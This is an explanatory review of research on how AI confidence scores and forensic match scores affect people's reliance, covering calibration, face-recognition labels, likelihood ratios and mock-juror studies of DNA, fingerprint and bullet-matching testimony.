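Unlike a source label, a confidence score can change from one output to the next. It could therefore help users rely on the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong, instead of only raising or lowering their deference to all its outputs. Whether it does depends partly on how accurate the scores are and partly on whether users have anything better to rely on when a score is low.

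### Where the number comes from

Many AI systems are classifiers, programs that choose among a fixed set of answers. A typical classifier computes a raw value for each possible answer and converts these values into predicted probabilities that add up to 1. One common method raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each value and divides each result by the sum of the results, so raw values of 2 for "match" and 0 for "no match" become 0.88 and 0.12. The system outputs the most probable answer, and the confidence score is usually that answer's probability. With two possible answers, that probability cannot fall below 50%.

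Answers with a confidence score of 88% are not necessarily right 88% of the time. A program may fit its training examples so closely that it assigns extreme probabilities to new cases, or it may be given cases unlike those examples, such as darker photographs or different people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites 2017 research that found modern neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI, were poorly calibrated and often wrong when their confidence was high.

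Developers can check calibration by grouping past answers by confidence score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its answers that were correct. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points. Their average, 7.5 points, is called the expected calibration error.

Confidence scores are simple to use if they match how often the machine is right. Someone with a 65% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, whose errors are independent of the machine's, should follow the machine when its score is 80% and keep their own answer when it is 55%. A low score is also a reason to check the answer again or consult another source.

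### An accurate score that did not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to judge whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, each with the chance out of 10 that someone with that characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they completed 40 more. In each, they gave their own answer, saw information from the model and then chose whether to submit their own answer or the model's. They gained 5 cents if the submitted answer was right and lost 2 if it was wrong.

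Half the participants saw a confidence score, expressed as the number of times out of 10 that the model was correct for similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated. They drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see many uncertain predictions.

Without scores, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With scores, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was similar when participants saw the model's confidence but not its answer, and had to choose whether to let it decide. The scores therefore affected trust as Zhang and colleagues had hoped, by making people follow the model more when it was more likely to be right.

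But seeing the score did not significantly change the accuracy of participants' final answers. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who did worse than the model at every level of confidence, including the lowest. When the model was very confident, participants usually agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change.

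Someone who knew only these averages should have followed the model whatever the score. Such a score has no value for Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, because it never changes which answer is more likely to be right. The score could still have helped a participant who knew which of their own answers were unusually reliable. The study had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

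### When users and machines fail on different cases

The value of confidence scores depends partly on whether the person and the machine find the same cases hard. Suppose a machine marks half its answers "high", of which 90% are right, and half "low", of which 60% are right, so that its overall accuracy is 75%. A person with 65% accuracy might be right in 80% of the "high" cases and 50% of the "low" ones. This person should always follow the machine, so the marks add nothing. Another person with the same overall accuracy might be right in 60% of the "high" cases and 70% of the "low" ones. By following the machine only when the mark is "high", this person would reach 80%, which is higher than either could achieve alone.

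Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage of this kind. They trained a second model without marital status, the most important fact, and told these participants that they had information the model lacked. This did not significantly change how often they switched. But the test was weak, because omitting marital status only lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary cases from 84% to 83%, so it caused few errors that people could correct.

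Specialised knowledge might provide a larger advantage. For example, a low score on a picture of a finch is more useful to a keen birdwatcher than to someone who knows nothing about birds. *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* tested this idea with images of plants and animals, showing people the predicted probability that each suggested label was correct.

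The machine's overall accuracy matters too. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify objects in 192 distorted images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. After answering alone, participants saw advice from one of three classifiers. One was much less accurate than the average person, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker green for greater confidence.

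Showing confidence scores increased the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, reduced them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. If 70% of final answers would otherwise have been correct, showing the scores would change that to about 73% with the best classifier and 64% with the worst. It also reduced the odds that people would change their first answer by 30% with the best classifier, but increased them by 56% with the worst. People with the best classifier therefore did better while changing fewer answers, which suggests that they were choosing more carefully when to follow it.

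It is hard to tell which property of the worst classifier caused the harm. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that it was also the most poorly calibrated, so its shading may have misled people. The shaded display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, and some of the extra switching could have come from seeing those alternatives rather than from the confidence levels.

### Labels that agree or disagree with the truth

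Some displays use grades instead of numbers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), chose "high", "medium" and "low" because percentages mean different things to different people, including researchers. For example, 75% has counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another. In the 2026 experiment, 184 adults attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle once, they saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a confidence label. The suggestion was correct for 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles, so the advice was generally better than participants' own answers.

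In eight puzzles the confidence label agreed with the truth, so a right suggestion was labelled "high" or a wrong one "low". In seven the label disagreed with the truth, with right suggestions labelled "low" or wrong ones "high", and in the other five it was "medium". Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers when the label agreed with the truth, but by only 2 points when it disagreed. The rate of appropriate reliance was 0.47 when the label agreed and 0.25 when it disagreed. This measure counts cases where the person accepted a correction or ended with the right answer despite wrong advice. It also counts cases where person and machine agreed and the person became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one.

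Fregosi and colleagues call the eight puzzles "calibrated", but the confidence labels there were far more informative than those of a statistically calibrated system would be. Such a system is still wrong on one in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. In these eight puzzles, "high" always meant the answer was right and "low" always meant it was wrong. In the other seven, the reverse was true. The 18-point difference therefore compares labels that were always accurate with labels that were always misleading, and the study had no group without labels to show how much either kind changed people's decisions.

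Participants saw both kinds of puzzle in the same session, and only 8 of the 15 "high" and "low" labels correctly indicated whether the suggestion was right. Participants therefore had little reason to follow the labels, but many did. Read as simple odds, the published measures of bias imply that people who started with a wrong answer accepted a correct suggestion roughly 65% of the time when its label was "high" and 15% when it was "low". People who started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong suggestion roughly 30% of the time when the label was "high" and 12% when it was "low".

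The puzzles themselves may explain some of these differences. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and labels, so the puzzles with misleading labels may also have been harder, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers suggest that participants sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, because participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the two did match (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). This difference is very small, and the ratings varied much more with the label, from 1.87 for "low" to 2.48 for "high", so participants seem to have judged usefulness largely by how confident the system appeared.

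### Scores that are too high or too low

Miscalibration in ordinary use is usually less extreme, and scores run somewhat too high or too low on average. Researchers at the National University of Singapore tested this milder kind in two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, they were right about 65% of the time. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the group's average.

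In the first experiment, the researchers did not tell participants how well the scores matched the AI's accuracy. Participants practised on 10 photographs without feedback, said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then judged 30 more. Only 26% to 29% of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI adopted more of its wrong answers, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones. Both groups apparently assumed the scores were accurate, and they improved less than the group whose scores were.

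In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice round which kind of AI they had and explained what this meant. They then gave feedback on the practice answers. Most participants now recognised miscalibration. Participants again received no feedback on the 30 main photographs, and the results were as follows.

| AI's average confidence (accuracy 70%) | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy over unaided answers |
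|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, underconfident | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, well calibrated | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, overconfident | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Misuse means switching to a wrong answer from the AI, and disuse means not switching to a right one. The high disuse rates seem to include photographs that participants had already identified correctly and so had no need to change. If participants had rejected 73% of the corrections to their mistakes, their accuracy could have risen by at most about 9.5 points, but the group with the well-calibrated AI gained 12.5.

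Knowing about the miscalibration did not significantly improve anyone's decisions. Compared with the same group in the first experiment, people who knew that their AI was overconfident adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones, with the disuse rate rising from 73.2% to 80.4%. These effects roughly cancelled out. People deferred to the AI less overall, with no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

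People would have done better to correct the scores. Someone who knows that they run 10 points too high can treat 80% as 70% and still use the advice. The explanation may have led people to distrust the scores more than they should have, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, twice the real gap. But the example cannot explain the result in the underconfident group. Its members learned that their AI was better than its scores suggested, so they should have followed it more, yet their disuse rate did not fall significantly. Both groups trusted the AI's answers less than the well-calibrated group did, although all three AIs were equally accurate, apparently because their distrust of the scores extended to the answers.

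### The user's own confidence

To use a machine's confidence score well, people need to compare it with a fair estimate of their own chance of being right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) links the mixed results of displaying AI confidence to this comparison, since people who overrate themselves will reject good advice even when its score is accurate. A randomised experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. An AI that often displays too much confidence could therefore make its users overconfident.

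In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, compared with about 5.8 when its advice was correct and 5.7 when it was incorrect. The displayed certainty seems to have affected participants' confidence more than the correctness of the advice did, though it is sensible to be somewhat more confident when a reliable adviser is sure.

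Confidence scores have less influence when people have other evidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its predictions were correct, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those predictions. In the question-answering task of *AI, Take the Wheel*, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. These results may understate how much a score matters in court, because a juror who has never seen a program perform cannot compare its score with its track record.

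*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) indicates in its title that people may wrongly reject even a high-confidence AI judgment when it accuses someone. Jurors may therefore respond differently to a confident incriminating output than to a confident answer to a logic puzzle.

### Decisions and scores attached to faces

Unlike most other kinds of machine output, a face recognition result is something lay people can judge for themselves, by looking at the two faces. Face recognition is therefore a good test of whether a machine's conclusion adds to people's own judgment or distorts it.

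Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers in Maryland pairs of photographs and asked how certain they were that the two showed the same person. They excluded volunteers who made mistakes with pairs of celebrities, leaving 343. Some saw no prior decision. The rest saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or another human. Each pair carried a "same" label for half of these volunteers and a "different" label for the other half, so the labels were wrong half the time. The labels had no confidence scores, so the study is a useful test of how a decision shown without one affects people's judgments.

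| Label shown | Judged "same" when the faces matched | Judged "same" when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A "same" label made volunteers more willing to call any pair of faces a match, and a "different" label made them less willing. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in threshold, or how much evidence people require before saying "yes". The labels did not significantly change discrimination, the ability to tell matching from non-matching pairs. This counts against an earlier suggestion that labels do harm by distracting people from the faces.

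In the same figures, volunteers who saw a correct label gave the answer on it about 2 points more often than volunteers who saw no label. Those who saw an incorrect label gave its answer 6 points more often if it was "same" and 4 points more often if it was "different". The differences are small, but they don't suggest that people were better at accepting correct decisions than at resisting incorrect ones.

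It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a human, although 18% of those asked about other people's ability to identify faces distrusted that ability, compared with 8% of those asked about computers' ability. This fits the earlier evidence that stated trust does not reliably predict behaviour. It also suggests that a source label has less effect when people can examine the evidence themselves, though the two groups of about 100 may have been too small to reveal a slight difference.

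Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of showing people numbers instead of decisions. They asked 149 US adults to compare a surveillance image of an armed robber with three men whom a face-recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 to the men at random. Participants rated how much each man resembled the robber, from 1 to 7, and then picked one of them or none. All three were presumably innocent, so picking any of them was a mistake.

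Higher scores made the faces look more similar. The same men received an average similarity rating of 4.21 with a score of 98, 3.58 with 90 and 3.20 with 84. But the scores did not affect whom participants identified. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5% chose the man with 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84. The study's title refers to both perception and decisions, but its evidence of a biased decision comes from another task, in which participants read random biographical details about the candidates. In that task, 51.2% of those who picked someone chose the man with a record of similar crimes.

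Automatically generated numbers may therefore influence accusations less than a suspicious biography does, but the two tasks are hard to compare. The faces were all White in the score task and all Black in the biography task, and participants were mostly White. The scores were also close together and near the top of the scale, so all three men may have seemed strong matches. With only 110 choices, the true share of choices for the man with a score of 98 could plausibly have been as high as 43%, enough to matter in a criminal investigation. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a memory check about the candidates' details.

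The scores might also have affected whether people picked anyone. About 74% did when the candidates had high scores, compared with 57% in the biography task. That comparison is only suggestive, because pilot participants had already rated the White candidates as more similar to their target than the Black ones. A better test would include both a group that saw no scores and searches in which one candidate was the robber. Without such searches, the study cannot show whether a score helps people pick the right person as well as leading them to the wrong one.

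Cues of this kind can also affect trained examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2012 study by Dror and colleagues, who shuffled the lists of possible matches from a fingerprint database before examiners saw them. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

### Why a similarity score looks like a probability

The term "biometric confidence score" is easy to misread. Participants in the face study were told that a higher score meant greater similarity to the robber, but the name suggests confidence that the two images show the same man. The 0-to-100 scale also looks like a percentage. Participants had no information about how often the program was wrong, and according to research cited by Fregosi and colleagues, people who lack this information tend to treat confidence as a substitute for accuracy.

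A confidence score depends on design choices that have little to do with probability. FaceNet, an open-source face-recognition program, computes a distance between two faces, and a lower number means the faces are more similar. A developer could convert that distance into a score out of 100 in many ways, and the same pair of faces might get 98 under one formula and 84 under another. To convert the score into a probability, the developer would need to know how often pairs of images of the same person, and pairs of images of different people, reach that score.

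The probability that a match is correct depends partly on how many people the program searched. Suppose the police have an image of a robber. Two images of the same person reliably score at least 98, and images of two strangers do so once in 100,000 comparisons. In a database of a million strangers, about ten will score that high by chance. Even if the robber is also in the database, a man found only through the search has about a 1 in 11 chance of being him. If the police instead compare the image with one man who, on other evidence, has an even chance of being the robber, the same score of 98 makes it almost certain that he is.

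## Match scores, likelihood ratios and algorithm testimony before mock jurors

Courts have the same difficulty with bullets, fingerprints and DNA as the police have with faces. A juror who hears that two bullets scored 0.989 knows how similar a program rated them, but has to decide whether the defendant is guilty. Two quantities come between the score and that decision. One is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, and the other is the probability that the two items share a source. Jurors often have to work out at least one of these without help. Matched deference would mean that jurors give a program's result the weight its likelihood ratio warrants.

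### How a program compares two bullets

Gun makers cut spiral grooves into the inside of a barrel. The raised strips between the grooves, called lands, scratch the bullet on its way out, and firearms examiners work on the theory that every barrel leaves its own pattern of scratches. An examiner compares two bullets side by side under a microscope and judges whether the patterns agree. The examiner also decides how much agreement is enough.

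In Rogers and Vanderplas's experiment, a program that Hare and colleagues published in 2017 replaces that judgement with a calculation. A scanner makes a 3D image of each strip of the bullet that a land has scratched. The program takes a cross-section where the marks are stable, removes the edges and smooths the rest twice. This leaves a jagged line, the signature, which traces the peaks and valleys of the scratches. To compare two signatures, the program measures several of their features and feeds them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply yes/no rules derived from examples. The forest produces a score from 0 (typical of different guns) to 1 (typical of the same gun). In an ordinary random forest, the score is the share of trees that vote for "same".

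Each bullet has several such strips, so comparing two bullets produces a grid of scores. The lands sit in a fixed order around the barrel, so if strip 5 of one bullet matches strip 1 of the other, strip 6 should match strip 2. When one gun fired both bullets, the high scores therefore form a diagonal across the grid. The program averages the scores where the bullets line up best, and jurors hear this average as the match score.

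In the mock trial, the examiner test-fired two bullets from the defendant's gun, and their match score against each other was 0.976. Both bullets were known to come from the same gun, so the score does not mean there was a 2.4% chance that they came from different guns.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

To find out how strong a score is as evidence, researchers have to run the program on many pairs of bullets whose origin they know. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of pairs from the same gun score above 0.95, and 0.5% of pairs from different guns do. A score above 0.95 is then 180 times as probable for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns, so the likelihood ratio is 180.

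The likelihood ratio depends on which guns the researchers compare. If guns of the same model leave similar marks, and 2% of pairs from different guns of that model score above 0.95, the ratio is only 45.

As with face matches, the probability that the bullets share a source also depends on the other evidence, so a ratio of 180 alone doesn't give that probability. If the police found the gun by searching a large collection of test-fired bullets, the odds of a shared source before considering the ratio could be 1 to 1,000. If they found it in the car of a man who resembled the robber, the odds might be 1 to 10. The table shows how a ratio of 180 should change the odds in each case.

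| Odds of a common source before the score | Odds after it | Probability of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.18 to 1 | 15% |
| 1 to 10 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 1 | 180 to 1 | 99.4% |

A juror who hears "180 times more probable" and concludes that the odds of a common source are 180 to 1 commits the prosecutor's fallacy. That conclusion is right only if the odds were even before this evidence. In the first row of the table, a juror who makes this mistake would treat a 15% chance as near certainty.

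Showing that a bullet came from the defendant's gun does not prove guilt. Someone else may have fired the gun, and comparing bullets cannot rule that out.

The cut-off of 0.95 also wastes information. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (2025), Morrison, Bali and colleagues object to such thresholds because they create a cliff edge. With the invented figures, a score just above 0.95 favours a common source by 180 to 1, while a score just below it favours different sources by about 10 to 1, because scores below 0.95 occur in 10% of same-gun pairs and 99.5% of different-gun pairs. Morrison and colleagues prefer a statistical model that gives a ratio for the exact score.

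Some forensic software reports a likelihood ratio directly, which spares jurors the first step. The main example is software for interpreting mixtures of several people's DNA, such as TrueAllele and STRmix in the United States. It compares the probability of the observed mixture if the suspect contributed to it with the probability if they did not. The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples* lists several reasons for caution. An analyst has to enter the number of contributors, which can be very hard to judge, and a wrong number can change the result. Two programs built on different assumptions can give contradictory results for the same sample. The software also returns a result for even the poorest sample, though an uninformative sample should give a ratio near 1.

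### How much weight jurors give the ratio

Researchers can calculate a juror's effective likelihood ratio by dividing the juror's odds after hearing the evidence by their odds before. A juror who moves from odds of 1:10 to 1:1 has treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 10, whatever the expert said.

People generally give forensic statistics far less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which lay people, students or professionals received numerical likelihood ratios. In all but one of the studies that allowed the comparison, the average effective ratio (the one implied by participants' judgments) was weaker than the ratio presented, and usually much weaker. A stated ratio of 1 million often produced a median effective ratio below ten. The same was true when the expert gave a random-match probability (the chance that a person picked at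 random would match) or used a phrase such as "extremely strong support".

Jurors might still be useful judges of such evidence if they gave more weight to stronger results, even while underrating all of them. Most of the studies found that people did give stronger results more weight, but nearly all compared only two ratios, usually very far apart. In the one experiment that compared five, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), people's average probabilities were about the same for ratios of 5 and 55. They were higher, but again about the same, for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. After comparing results across studies, Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into "weak" and "strong", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450, and they recommend testing this idea.

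The fingerprint experiment that Rogers and Vanderplas cite only partly fits this pattern. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) gave a national sample of jury-eligible adults a robbery case. The examiner either declared a match or said how many times more probable the observed similarity was if the defendant had left the print than if someone else had. Rogers and Vanderplas report no significant difference between the ratios. But according to the study's abstract, participants lowered their estimates for the weaker statistical evidence, though they otherwise did not distinguish between the ratios.

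The project notes *Chapter 12 Project IMPL*, from the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), a US research centre, help to reconcile the two accounts. Jurors' responses to the lowest ratio, 10, differed significantly from their responses to the highest, which the notes give as 1,000,000, but not from their responses to 10,000. So jurors did not ignore the number entirely, but they should have distinguished sharply between 10 and 10,000. For a juror who starts at odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 10 should lead to a probability of about 9%, and a ratio of 10,000 to about 99%. The boundary that Morrison and colleagues propose also lies between those two ratios, so their idea would predict a difference here.

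Jurors have reason to discount match statistics somewhat, because laboratories make mistakes. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people. Accounting for these errors reduces the likelihood ratio from 10,000 to about 909 if the random-match probability is 1 in 10,000, and from a million to about 999 if it is 1 in a million. A juror who suspects this error rate should therefore treat the two statistics almost identically, so jurors who respond similarly to very large numbers are not necessarily confused. But treating the likelihood ratio as less than ten would make sense only if the laboratory falsely reported a match in more than about one in ten such comparisons.

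How researchers ask the question accounts for some of the rest. Participants who must answer with a whole percentage from 1 to 99 cannot show an effective ratio above 9,801, even if they move from 1% to 99%. Several studies also asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty, and a juror who fully accepts a DNA match may still see an innocent explanation for it.

People also seem to limit how much weight they give each kind of evidence. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (2015), Thompson and Newman found that participants gave the same statistics more weight when they described DNA than when they described shoe prints. When participants stated their beliefs about the shoe print as odds, a likelihood ratio of 1 million moved them no further than one of 100. They may have doubted that a shoe print could be that informative. Jurors have no comparable experience of a bullet-matching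 program, so the limit they would apply to it is hard to predict.

An obvious remedy is to explain what the ratio means, but research on likelihood ratios had seldom included an explanation before Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025). For *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, they filmed an expert testifying about a voice recording, with a ratio of either 30 or 3,000. Only some participants heard the expert explain likelihood ratios. The analysis here excludes people who began at even odds, because for them the correct answer and the prosecutor's fallacy coincide. Among the rest, 7 of 232 participants used the ratio correctly with the explanation and 2 of 272 without it. The fallacy occurred in 13% of those who heard the explanation and 17% of those who did not. Thompson and colleagues did not consider this convincing evidence that the explanation helped.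 Participants gave the ratio more weight when they thought better of the testimony and the expert. That is reasonable if their impressions reflect the quality of the method, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

Other experiments have produced much higher rates of the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and Newman showed people two fallacious restatements of the evidence and asked whether each was correct. Among those who had received a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one, compared with 78% for a random-match probability and 26% for a verbal phrase. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants just agreed with a sentence that resembled the testimony. Rates inferred from people's own estimates are probably a better guide to how often jurors commit the fallacy unprompted.

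### The same statistic in different words

Jonathan Koehler, a decision-making researcher who advised the defence in the O. J. Simpson trial, tested two wordings of the same DNA statistic in experiments published in 2001. According to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), some mock jurors heard the probability that the suspect would match by coincidence, such as 0.1%. Others heard a frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, in a sentence that drew attention to other people who would also match. The two versions were otherwise identical. Times Higher Education reported that 56% of the first group thought the defendant was at least 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of the second. Many in the second group put the chance below 1%.

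A figure of 0.1% encourages a juror to think about one man and how unlucky he would have to be to match by chance, while 1 in 1,000 makes it easier to imagine a city full of people and count those who match. Koehler also asked jurors how many people would match in a population of 500,000. Rogers and Vanderplas report that 60.7% of those given the frequency answered correctly, compared with 42.1% of those given the probability. The frequency seems to have helped people understand one implication of the statistic.

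But understanding that implication does not always lead to a better verdict. With a frequency of 1 in 1,000, about 500 people in that population would match, and a juror with no other evidence should doubt that the defendant is the source. Koehler also used a frequency of 1 in a billion, at which hardly anyone else on Earth would match. A juror who then puts the chance that the defendant is the source below 1% is badly wrong, unless they suspect a laboratory error. The wording does not help jurors tell the two situations apart.

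Lincoln, Southerland and Jarrett-Luck, in *The persuasive powers of DNA*, found the same pattern in verdicts. Their 200 university students were more likely to convict in a murder case when the statistic was 0.1% and concerned the defendant than when it was 1 in 1,000 and concerned a wider group. Like Koehler, they changed both the form of the number and the people it referred to, so either could have caused the difference. Across the literature, Morrison and colleagues found no format that consistently brought people's judgments closer to Bayes' rule.

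Many forensic organisations recommend verbal phrases, either with the number or instead of it. Phrases avoid some confusion over numbers but can be misread. In a study by Martire and colleagues (2014), 64% of participants treated the evidence as favouring the defence when an expert said it gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution. This figure was 13% among those who received the corresponding number, and 32% among those who saw where the phrase fell on the full scale from weak to extremely strong.

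Experts also do not always use the phrases as the scales define them. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that most examiners found "strong support" for two face photographs showing the same person, although the calculated likelihood ratio was about 27. A European scale reserves that phrase for ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000. A juror who heavily discounts such a statement might judge the strength of the evidence more accurately than one who looks up the scale.

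### DNA statistics in a realistic trial

Most of this research uses short written cases, but *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) came much closer to a real trial. Its 480 participants had answered jury summonses in Wilmington, Delaware, on days when the court did not need them. They watched a 70-minute filmed trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

In the film, a masked man robs a bank and discards a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood. Mitochondrial DNA from the hairs matches the defendant's. This type of DNA survives in very small samples, but everyone in the same maternal line shares it, so it identifies people less precisely than ordinary DNA. An FBI analyst testifies that the match excludes 99.98% of white men and, under questioning, agrees that six white men in the area would not be excluded. The defence expert objects that the FBI also declines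 to exclude people who differ from the sample at a single position. Counting them raises the number from six to about 57.

Kaye and colleagues had the prosecutor avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, to see how many jurors would commit it on their own. The defence lawyer, however, argued that the match was worthless because dozens of other men could have left the hairs. That is also a fallacy, since evidence that narrows the possible sources in a city to 57 men is far from worthless.

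After deliberating, 40% of jurors agreed that the DNA evidence was worthless, and only half disagreed. Almost half agreed that it showed "about a 1% chance" that someone else had committed the crime. That answer may reflect the prosecutor's fallacy, or a juror may have reached the same figure by reasoning validly from other evidence. Kaye and colleagues very roughly estimate that 16% of jurors committed the fallacy. Only 69% accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of the population, although this followed from both experts' figures. During deliberations, some jurors questioned whether an FBI database of about 5,000 people could represent the town.

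Kaye and colleagues conclude that the statistic did not overwhelm jurors, and that mistakes favouring the defence were more common than those favouring the prosecution. The first conclusion is well founded, but the second partly reflects the script, because jurors heard a lawyer argue for one fallacy and not the other.

The experiment also cannot show whether jurors gave the match the right weight, because nobody recorded their beliefs before they heard about it. Before deliberation, the median juror thought it 80% likely that the defendant was the robber. The defence expert's figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 507. If the source of the hairs was the robber, 80% would be right only for a juror who had started at odds of 1 to 127, and the right figure would be higher for a juror who had started with higher odds.

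Deliberation raised the median to 90%. Jurors seldom clearly claimed that the match was worthless. More often, they argued about how to combine it with the other evidence, and one pointed out that the 57 men would not all be six feet tall with a scar on their face. A juror who reads a transcript alone does not hear such arguments from other jurors.

### Admitting that the method can fail

Fingerprint examiners have described a match in many ways, from simply saying that two prints "matched" to claiming that the chance of two people sharing a print is 1 in 10 to the 86th power. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, tested a range of such phrases in two studies. The phrasing had little effect on how likely people thought the suspect was to be guilty. People gave the evidence much less weight if the examiner admitted that the identification could be mistaken,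 whichever side's questions prompted the admission.

The admission had less effect when the examiner also described the method for comparing prints. In 2009 the US National Research Council had criticised the examiners' standard procedure as too vague to count as a validated method, so a description of its steps provides little evidence of how often it fails and little reason for more confidence.

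Garrett and Mitchell did not vary how often the examiner was wrong, so their result shows an overall shift. An examiner with an excellent record and one with a poor record can both truthfully say that a mistake is possible.

An error rate is more informative than a bare admission that errors can happen. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 online participants a written trial about a convenience-store robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the robbery was either a fingerprint comparison or a voice comparison, and the researchers chose the voice comparison because it was an unfamiliar technique. The expert either declared an identification or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions either included error rates or were generic, which made eight versions of the trial.

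The odds of a participant voting guilty were about seven times as high with a fingerprint as with a voice comparison. If 60% had voted guilty on the fingerprint, about 18% would have done so on the voice comparison. Presenting error rates reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint case, with an odds ratio of 0.32, which would lower 60% to about 32%, but had no such effect in the voice case.

The researchers attribute this to jurors weighing the evidence according to what they already believe about its reliability. A juror who thinks fingerprints are infallible learns more from an error rate than one who already expects mistakes in voice comparison. This is close to how a rational juror should behave, and is among the more encouraging results in this literature. Yet error rates did not reduce guilty votes when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio, according to CSAFE's 2020 summary of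 the study. Jurors may have thought the ratio already allowed for error, but it usually does not, because it describes how rare the observed similarity is rather than how often the laboratory makes a mistake.

The low conviction rate with voice evidence may be the more relevant result for algorithms. CSAFE warns that jurors may distrust a new technique even if it is more accurate than the one it replaces. A confident presentation might correct such under-reliance, but it would be just as persuasive for a new technique that did not work.

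### Adding an algorithm to the examiner's testimony

In all of these studies, a human expert reports a statistic. Rogers and Vanderplas asked what happens when the expert also reports a program's result. Of the 591 people who completed their survey, they analysed the 569 who passed both attention checks. The trial had twelve versions (a 3 × 2 × 2 design), which presented each of three conclusions with or without the algorithm and with or without images.

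The examiner's conclusion had by far the largest effect.

| Conclusion | Match score, where jurors heard one | Participants | Voted to convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0.034 | 196 | 5% |
| Inconclusive | 0.34 | 191 | 7% |
| Identification | 0.989 | 182 | 62% |

Jurors also distinguished between whether the gun had fired the bullet and whether the defendant had committed the crime, which critics of forensic testimony often doubt they can do. Those who heard an identification but voted to acquit put the probability of the first at 76% on average, and of the second at 60%. They were right to separate the two, because the bullet was the only evidence against him.

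Participants gave similar estimates of the two probabilities with and without the algorithm, and Rogers and Vanderplas found no discernible effect on how reliable, credible or scientific the evidence seemed. People who read about the algorithm were slightly more inclined to call firearms evidence in general "moderately reliable" and less inclined to call it "extremely reliable".

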